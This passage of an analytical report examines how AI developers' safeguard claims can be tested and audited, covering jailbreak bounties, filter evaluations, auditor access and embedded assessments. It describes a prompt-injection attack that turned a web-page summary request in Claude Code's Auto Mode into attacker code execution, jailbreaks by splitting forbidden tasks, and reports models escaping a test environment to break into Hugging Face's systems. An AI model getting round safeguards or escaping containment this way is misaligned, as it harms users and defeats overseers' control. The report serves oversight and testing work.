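A failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one test. According to Brinsa, OpenAI wrote to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three fell short of its current policy expectations, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. GAO judged the information as a whole, so it counted a single test, which ChatGPT failed.

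Both counts could be accurate. The three answers might have contained everything dangerous, or the plan might have come together from many answers that each looked acceptable when reviewed separately. The standards also differed, since OpenAI asked whether answers met its policy while GAO asked whether the information was usable. Specialists could separate these effects by grading each of the 325 answers alone and then the whole conversation, using the same definition of harm.

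The other companies' replies, in Brinsa's account, mostly concern users who lie. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined tester can sometimes succeed by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said that it layers its safeguards because any one of them can fail. Brinsa objects that layers don't help much if they all depend on what the user claims to be doing. That dependence is a serious problem for dual-use information, where often only the purpose separates a legitimate request from a harmful one. It matters less for a filter that blocks certain weapons information whatever reason the user gives.

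SpaceXAI wrote that it has separate moderation policies for paid US accounts. Brinsa cites a FedScoop report that the company considers these accounts lower-risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's investigators paid for upgrades to Grok, Claude and Gemini during the tests. An attacker can do the same, so testers should try both free and paid accounts and report the results separately.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News. Outsiders can't check this by repeating the tests, because GAO withheld the details to prevent misuse. The companies could get the findings on request, so if they now block GAO's exact prompts, they may have fixed only those prompts.

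### Familiar attacks and new ones

Young tested ten public filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts written for the study. The most accurate filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

Young suggests that the filter's developers may have trained it on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research work. But one of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A tester could separate the two causes by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If accuracy still fell sharply, prior exposure to the public prompts would be the more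 likely cause.

New attacks can also undermine a developer's confidence in a safeguard that did well in earlier tests. Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, normally with the user's permission. In Auto Mode, a classifier determines which actions can go ahead without it. One danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. This kind of attack can succeed without a malicious user.

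Anthropic was confident enough in Auto Mode to make it the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026, and its staff said that almost everyone at the company used it (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, cites attack tests by company staff and outside testers, a study with 1,053 paid participants, and an analysis of real sessions. Anthropic says Auto Mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure.

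Twelve days after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Auto Mode. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the attack started with a request to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's machine. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives success rates of 60% to 80% on small samples, with three successes in five runs for the main attack.

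Three successes in five runs are enough to rule out a very low success rate for this attack. If it worked only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more successes would be about one in 100,000. But the 60% estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%. It also can't be used to estimate how often attacks in general succeed, because researchers naturally publish attacks that work.

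Rehberger's result also doesn't disprove Anthropic's comparison with manual review, because a person might have approved the same action. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests. Someone would have to try the attack on users in both auto mode and manual review to see which protects them better.

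Machine Heart describes a separate test of Auto Mode on 128 ambiguous permission decisions, which found a false-negative rate of 81%. The testers deliberately chose unclear cases, so the rate on everyday work is probably much lower. But many of the risky changes went through file edits, which the classifier doesn't check, so a better classifier wouldn't catch them.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley, it described the classifier as a best-effort measure and said that users who need a firm barrier should isolate the program from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. This is good advice, but a user who had read only that Auto Mode was at least as safe as manual review could easily have missed the need for it. That claim concerned how Auto Mode performed in Anthropic's own tests, but someone who uses Claude Code on unfamiliar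 web pages also needs to know what a skilled attacker can do.

### Risks to testers

Testing jailbreaks from ordinary accounts is generally riskier for the tester than testing false positives, because it usually breaks the product's terms of use and the developer's monitoring may not distinguish testers from real attackers. A ban can end a study halfway through and cut off an account that the tester also needs for work. It is somewhat unclear how anti-hacking laws apply, because legislators wrote them mostly to address break-ins, not people misleading a chatbot through their own accounts. Testers may also obtain dangerous information that they can't safely store or share.

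In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find, and that the companies should adopt the kind of disclosure system the cybersecurity industry built decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem and a stake in the solution.

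A safe harbour would give testers more protection. The developer promises not to sue or permanently ban people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as using only their own accounts, reporting findings privately and not spreading harmful material. The promise would need to cover bans because they are more likely than lawsuits. It couldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and the developer could still argue that a tester had broken the rules.

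It is hard to recognise good-faith testers without changing the test. If they register their accounts in advance, the developer could treat those accounts differently, knowingly or not. If they stay anonymous, a real attacker who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. As a compromise, testers could give their account names and test plan to a university or another independent body before they start. That body would share this information with the developer only after the test or if the developer suspended an account. The developer could then check that the tester had followed the plan and restore any suspended account. Until then, it would have treated the tester like any other user.

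## What bug bounties and paid red teaming can show

A developer can remove most of the legal and account risks of testing its safeguards by inviting people to attack them. In a bug bounty the developer pays for successful attacks, while in paid red teaming it pays testers for their time, whether or not they succeed. The developer also writes the rules, and readers can conclude little from a result without knowing them.

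### How a safeguard bounty works

The developer gives participants access to a protected model and a list of forbidden questions or tasks. Participants look for a jailbreak and submit the model's answers, and a grader decides which ones count.

Anthropic ran its first bounty for Constitutional Classifiers with HackerOne, which manages bounties. Sharma and colleagues report that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the filters blocked at least three. Over two months, they tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic described the system's design to the testers, and for most of the programme it told them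 which answers had passed and let them try once more. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, as the rules required, so none counted as a universal jailbreak. Nine answered at least seven and would have counted if the rules had required only seven. If answers had needed as much detail as the unprotected model's, no report would have answered more than five.

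The grader made the best reports look more dangerous than they were. Some testers reworded a question so innocently that the answer was fairly harmless too, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. The payment rule had the opposite effect, because testers earned the reward at half the detail and so had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Because of a deployment error, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the whole product would have to count it, since an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

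### Anthropic's later programmes

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of its safeguards built to block questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, but the headline figures of an estimated 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats cover only the 339 who passed at least one level.

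Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer, and decided that the other two didn't qualify. The number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be one, two or four, depending on who judges them.

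In May 2025, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the programme ended but gives no results. The results probably appeared the following year, when Cunningham and colleagues reported on a filter guarding the same model. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions in half as much detail as an unprotected model. They said this took an average of 27 hours' work.

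The final system in that paper did better. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. (The paper's abstract states only the weaker result that no attack matched an unprotected model on all eight.) Anthropic had also improved the rules by raising the top reward to $35,000, paying extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail, and giving testers old questions with their grading criteria to practise on.

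### Turning hours into a limit

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that they find none in $H$ hours is $e^{-\lambda H}$. If they find none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/H$ (the rule of three). Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours gives a limit of about one per 1,000 hours.

| Programme | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper limit per 1,000 hours |
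|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Final system in the 2026 paper | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |

The public challenge's result hardly differs from the first bounty's, though it sounds much worse. If the true rate were one finding per 3,700 hours in both, a programme of 3,000 hours would find nothing about 44% of the time. The newest system has the loosest limit only because people spent the fewest hours attacking it.

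As with high-risk vulnerabilities, the comparison with the filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in about 695,000 attempts on the older system. If the final system had the same rate, they would still find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time.

The hours are estimates. Anthropic counts the blocks of time in which each account was active and adjusts the total using testers' own reports, which may be too high. For the first bounty, its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious summary. Across that interval, the limit ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 hours, so this uncertainty matters less than the assumption that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak.

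### Why the hours are not comparable

That assumption is clearly wrong for beginners. In the first bounty, 3,000 hours divided among 183 active testers is about 16 hours each, or 26 by the central estimate. The people who later found universal jailbreaks in the filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 27 hours on average. Many testers in the first bounty probably stopped before they had much chance of success. A total of 1,000 hours of testing may well turn up less when split among a hundred people than when split among ten.

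The public challenge shows how badly the formula can fail. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the seven days, they spent about 2,600 hours in the first five. Nobody passed all eight levels in that time, so the formula would have given an upper limit of 1.1 successes per 1,000 hours. In the next two days, four people succeeded in about 1,100 hours, or 3.8 per 1,000. If the rate had been steady, there was less than a 1% chance that all four successes would fall in the last two days. Participants needed time to work through the levels and may have learned from one another. The prizes, announced on the third day, may also have drawn stronger attackers.

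Hours spent on shared methods also count for less, as repeated requests from one user do, but differences in skill matter even more. If experts contributed only a tenth of the 3,000 hours in the first bounty, the limit for experts is one universal jailbreak per 100 hours, ten times looser than the overall limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in a footnote. In the bounty for an intermediate version of their filter, no jailbreak produced answers that matched an unprotected model's on all the questions, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

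The time a successful tester reports is also a poor measure of difficulty. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which the paper notes is the longest minimum discovery time among its four systems. But testers made 13 discoveries in the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the fastest of 13 will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

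Finally, people stop trying when they don't expect to win. At one success per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 prize is worth $15 an hour on average, and nearly everyone gets nothing. Partial rewards help, and the first bounty's total payout comes to about $20 an hour by the central estimate. But partial successes also become rarer as a safeguard gets stronger, so a bounty attracts less effort when the remaining weaknesses are harder to find.

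### The Fable 5 bounty

Anthropic ran into this problem with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to its system card for the model, Anthropic ran a two-part bounty with the AI security company Gray Swan. In a private competition, participants attacked Fable 5 itself. After 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, Anthropic began paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them engaged. The public competition received about 100,000 attempts, or very roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task.

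The public competition's result gives an upper limit of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours for Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, including the same classifier and a second detector that Anthropic had retrained to read Opus 4.8's internal activations. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems weren't identical.

Anthropic chose tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if an attack failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not the model's lack of ability. Without such a check, a bounty can make a weak model look well protected.

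The bounty's rules also denied attackers API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and kept them from rewinding a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker had neither limit, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short tasks. It got Opus 4.8, with that model's normal safeguards, to complete 57%, so Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger. But the bounty probably still understated what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

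The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress than the bounty participants. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an automated attack, though not reliably for a complete one. The institute warned that its interim results don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. The results are consistent with the bounty's because the bounty counted only completed tasks. Someone who heard only that 100,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak would probably be surprised by how quickly experts got partway to one.

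### How other bounties compare

OpenAI's biology bounties use a narrower definition of success. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. The 2026 program covered only the model in the Codex desktop app, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

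Fewer questions make the prize easier to win, but allowing only one prompt makes it harder. Anthropic's testers could lead the model towards a harmful answer over many messages. An OpenAI bounty with no winner would therefore be little evidence about attackers who use many messages.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and continuous, doubled the prize to $50,000 and made GPT-5.6 its main target. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which for the GPT-5.5 round covered every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI's announcement includes no results from earlier rounds, while Anthropic has published hours, attempts and successes for several of its programmes. Anthropic's figures are much more useful to outsiders, even though they include more failures.

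The biology prize is also small by the standards of computer security. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), so someone who is good at both kinds of work has a financial reason to prefer that programme.

Outside companies also run contests. Gray Swan's offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such a contest can test several companies' models under the same rules, which no developer's own bounty does. But Gray Swan also works for Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent.

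### When the developer is the judge

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on paid testing of Fable 5.1 by the security company Trajectory Labs. The testers spent about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11, Fable 5.1 had done only things its policy allows.

In one of the eleven sessions, the model found and fixed a flaw. In the other ten, testers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces without revealing the overall goal. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The other four did, but only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own.

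This argument is sensible, and Anthropic published enough detail for readers to disagree with it. But the argument depends on a prediction that someone could easily test by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something important, even though no single answer broke the policy. Anthropic counted no successes, but an outside judge could reasonably have counted four.

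Reports from the public can also be hard to check. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Specialists could check the second point from the outputs alone, but checking the first requires reliable records of which model wrote each answer.

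Written rules reduce this discretion. With its industry partners, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak's level depends on its total score for how much it improves on existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The developer may raise this level but not lower it.

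The first score still depends heavily on judgement. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however widely it works. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helps to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it lets a developer dismiss a jailbreak by pointing to what other models can do. An outside panel should therefore decide at least this score.

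### Missing testers and unexplained silence

The best attackers may never enter a bounty program. Academics may refuse a confidentiality agreement that stops them from publishing, and others may not want to prove their identity. Some can sell or use a jailbreak elsewhere. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN had 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN has an interest in the subject, and the 11 may all be narrow, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Still, the numbers show that outsiders can have useful knowledge that a bounty doesn't collect. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the export controls, also outside the bounty.

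Developers can partly answer this objection by combining bounties with hourly pay, government testing and an open channel for reports. Anthropic opened such a channel on HackerOne when it redeployed Fable 5. These measures bring in more people, but they can't show how many skilled attackers still don't take part.

A bounty that ends without an announcement is even harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody succeeded, or someone did and signed a confidentiality agreement, or hardly anyone tried. OpenAI raised the prize for GPT-5.5 before that round had finished, perhaps because nobody had won, or perhaps to attract more testers.

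The developer can remove most of this ambiguity without revealing any attacks. Before the bounty starts, it should give an outside judge the questions, the pass mark and the exact configuration, and promise to publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they are. The results should include how many people were admitted and how many were active, their hours and attempts, the distribution of partial successes, the money paid, and how many reports the judge rejected and why. The developer should break down the hours by experience so that readers can calculate a separate limit for experts.

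### Planting weaknesses on purpose

If testers find nothing, even a perfectly reported bounty can't show whether there was nothing to find or they searched poorly. One way to measure how well they search is to plant weaknesses and count how many they find, a technique software engineers call error seeding.

An independent team would make a test copy of the protected model and add about ten weaknesses of varying difficulty. For example, the team might turn off the filter for one rare language or make the filter ignore one kind of cipher. Neither the testers nor the graders would know what the team had planted, and anyone who found a weakness would earn the normal reward.

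Suppose the testers find six of the ten planted weaknesses and no real ones. If real weaknesses are equally hard to find, the testers have about a 40% chance of missing each one and a $0.4^N$ chance of missing all $N$. That falls below 5% when $N$ is four, so the result is good evidence against four or more real weaknesses of that kind. But ten plants give only a rough estimate of the testers' skill. Their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, in which case the result is good evidence only against nine or more. If they find just one of the ten, their failure to find real weaknesses is very weak evidence that there are none.

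The 128-token error in Anthropic's first bounty was an accidental version of this experiment. Only one report appeared to achieve a universal jailbreak because of it, which might suggest that the testers weren't searching very thoroughly. This is weak evidence, though, because Sharma and colleagues don't say how long the error lasted or how many testers it affected.

The main difficulty is choosing realistic weaknesses. The team can plant only the kinds of weakness it has thought of, and the most worrying real ones may be kinds that nobody has thought of. Old jailbreaks that the developer has fixed are probably the best source, because real attackers found them and their difficulty is partly known. The team must exclude any that have become public. Planted weaknesses can also distract testers from real ones, since someone who finds an easy way in has little reason to keep looking. To limit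 this, the team could give most testers the ordinary system and a random minority the altered copy, then use the minority's detection rate to interpret what the majority failed to find.

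## What auditors with inside access can verify

Outsiders can't check a trigger rate through even a well-run bounty, because the developer calculates that rate from its own traffic. They need access that the public lacks, and which records they need depends on the figure they are checking.

### Which records each claim requires

To recount triggers, an auditor needs traffic logs that cover both the exchanges the filter blocked and the ones it let through. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the developer's total. A list of times, account codes, session codes, model versions and filter decisions, without any conversation text, would be enough to check Fable 5's launch figure of triggers in less than 5% of sessions. It would also show whether a few accounts had most of the triggers.

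An auditor looking for missed harm has to read a random sample of unflagged exchanges, usually a large one because harm is rare. The conversations may no longer exist. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so an auditor who arrived in November could not sample ordinary traffic from June unless someone had set a random sample aside at the time. Some business customers' contracts also bar the developer from storing their conversations at all. The auditor should report what share of traffic is missing for these reasons.

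Auditors can use filter scores to check the threshold. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of traffic and catches 90% of a secret set of harmful requests. The scores might show that a slightly lower threshold would block 0.06% and catch 97%. The published figures would be accurate, but the developer would be missing more than three times as many harmful requests to avoid blocking one more exchange in every 10,000. Auditors can also use the scores to detect a temporary change to the threshold. If the filter blocks everything above a fixed score, the lowest score among the blocked exchanges should stay close to the stated threshold during the measurement period and after it.

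An auditor who can test versions of the system with some safeguards switched off can measure what each layer adds. Suppose a filter alone misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and the model alone answers 60. About three requests get past both if the two fail independently, but 50 do if the model answers every request the filter misses. Testing only the complete system would give the right total, but it wouldn't show whether the filter blocks any requests that the model would have answered.

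Claims such as "we know of no universal jailbreak" depend on incident records. The auditor should start with bounty reports, customer complaints and police requests, and check whether the developer recorded each confirmed failure as a miss. They should also check whether the logs show the same dates, accounts and filter decisions as the incident file. These records also show how long each failure lasted before anyone noticed.

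### The order of work

The auditor first gets a full written definition of the figure. The developer should settle this definition before the auditor recounts, because otherwise the developer can change it to explain away any difference between the two results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a similar approach to the risk of AI models deceiving their developers, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

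A hypothetical developer reports that its filter blocked 0.05% of exchanges last month and that 8% of those blocks were wrong.

| Figure | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 20,000,000 | 19,300,000 |
| Blocks | 10,000 | 11,600 |
| Trigger rate | 0.050% | 0.060% |
| Blocks that were wrong under the developer's policy | 8% | 12% |
| Blocks of harmless exchanges, whatever the policy | Not published | 22% |

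To recount, the auditor runs their own query on the raw event log, since copying a number from the developer's dashboard would repeat any mistake in it. Here the dashboard had counted several blocks in a row as one and included 700,000 automatic retries in the total. Both mistakes are easy to make, and both lowered the rate.

Next, specialists regrade a random sample of 500 blocked exchanges without knowing what the filter or the developer's grader decided. The auditor mixes in 500 unblocked exchanges on similar topics, because specialists who knew that every exchange had been blocked might assume there was a good reason. A blocked exchange often has no answer, which would reveal the filter's decision, so the specialists should see either only the requests or exchanges that are all cut off at a comparable point. Two specialists grade each exchange separately, and a third resolves disagreements.

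As in tests from ordinary accounts, the specialists judge both whether an exchange was harmful and whether the developer's published policy restricts it. In the example, the developer's grader had marked 40 of the 500 blocks as wrong. The specialists agree about those 40 and add 20 that the grader missed, where the policy plainly allows the request, so 12% of the blocks were wrong. They also find 50 blocked requests that were harmless but on topics the developer deliberately restricts. Counting those as wrong too would raise the figure to 22%.

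Together, the differences can make the published rate too low by a factor of two or three, even if nobody lied. The developer's figures imply that the filter wrongly blocked 0.004% of all exchanges. The auditor's figures imply 0.007% under the developer's own policy and 0.013% if every block of a harmless request counts as an error.

The auditor then reruns the developer's safeguard tests with the same prompts, configuration and grader. A mismatch at this stage points to a mistake such as the misconfigured runs behind OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra. If the results match, the auditor changes one part at a time, for example by writing new prompts of the same kind. The auditor also needs to change the attacks. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, a case study published by the AI Security Institute in November 2026, describes how one component of an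 evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

Finally, the auditor reports every difference with its cause and size. A bare "pass" would be much less useful, because a buyer may care about a gap that a government would ignore.

### What government testers have done

Government bodies have had some of the best access to safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI, the US testing body, and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave the testers systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and live classifier scores. One universal jailbreak the testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. OpenAI said the UK team had sent it more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in its biology safeguards.

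The AI Security Institute has since reported that its biosecurity testing with the two companies found "dozens of vulnerabilities including new universal jailbreak paths". This is strong evidence that the testing was worthwhile, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing the hours spent or the number of attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the institute ran before the model's release. It ran them with the cyber classifiers turned off to see what the model would attempt without the safeguards meant to block such activity. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Because the classifiers were off, this result can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would get through in the public product.

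The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, also reports tests with safeguards disabled. Both Astra models solved a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. To measure what OpenAI's filters add, the testers would have to repeat the exercise with the filters on and publish both results. If the models solved the network nearly as often, the filters would be doing little against that kind of attack. (The filters might also stop legitimate security work on the same network, which would need its own test.)

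Developers can also withdraw access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. The gap seems to have been short, since the institute's December publications cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. But a tester that needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model has a reason to be careful about how it describes the current one.

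### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

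Because the safeguards were relaxed, these results mostly reflect how the companies had trained their models to refuse. They don't show how well the products would have resisted misuse with their usual safeguards in place. Neither company checked the other's count of safeguard triggers or sampled its traffic. A competitor would be a poor choice to do so, since the logs contain customers' conversations and commercial secrets.

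The exchange was still useful as a check on the tests. Each company had developed its models alongside its own tests, so those tests might miss weaknesses that another company's would find. A rival also has the staff and computing power to run a serious evaluation, and little reason to overlook flaws. However, it may grade too harshly because it is a competitor, or too leniently in the hope of similar treatment, so an outside grader should check a sample of the answers.

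### What an assurance level would mean for a safeguard figure

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At low levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

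The table applies the levels to a claim that a filter blocks 0.05% of traffic. The sentences in the last column are illustrations, not wording from the paper.

| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | "The records we received support 0.05% for this configuration." |
| AAL-2 | More non-public access, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | "We drew our own sample, questioned staff and found the same rate." |
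| AAL-3 | Fewer remaining assumptions, with methods that aren't yet feasible | "We also tested whether the logs were complete." |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | "The company could not have hidden a materially different rate from us." |

For most published figures, AAL-2 would be a big improvement, because the most likely problems are bad definitions and careless counting. An auditor can find both while trusting that the logs are intact. The top two levels matter more when a developer would gain a lot from deceiving the auditor, for instance if a government made a model's release conditional on the figure.

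Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. Findings about safeguards would expire often. If an audit of Fable 5's biology filter had been completed in July 2026, its findings would have expired in August, when Anthropic replaced the filter.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early examples. In one of them, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

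Later that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two groups couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Auditors therefore need enough time to read logs as well as access to them.

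On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Six people, four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
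| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitors | Monitor assessment agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, no payment |

Most of this is alignment work, which concerns what the models themselves try to do. METR's provisional assessment of the monitors comes closest to checking a safeguard, and Apollo's question about detectability is partly relevant. But OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the announced assessments includes recounting how often OpenAI's filters block customers or looking for misuse the filters missed.

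The monitor work could still be a model for such a check. Monitors for AI agents and for customers both have a trigger rate, false alarms and misses, so the same recounting and regrading would work for both. The cases would differ, because an AI agent that misbehaves inside the company isn't much like a customer who lies about being a chemist.

### Conditions on site

The terms of access vary by assessor, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's devices with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, a large number of past transcripts and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for,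 what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so its public report will omit any problems found in them, however serious. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access or redactions.

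Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and publish any it found. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

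There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because employees can be wrong or speak imprecisely about systems they don't run. But the engineer's remark is most valuable when the logs are missing or nobody thought to request them, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether the assessor can publish it. A fairer rule would give OpenAI a deadline to confirm, deny or correct the remark, and let the assessor publish a general description of the topic if OpenAI missed the deadline.

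### Is this the access that Altman promised?

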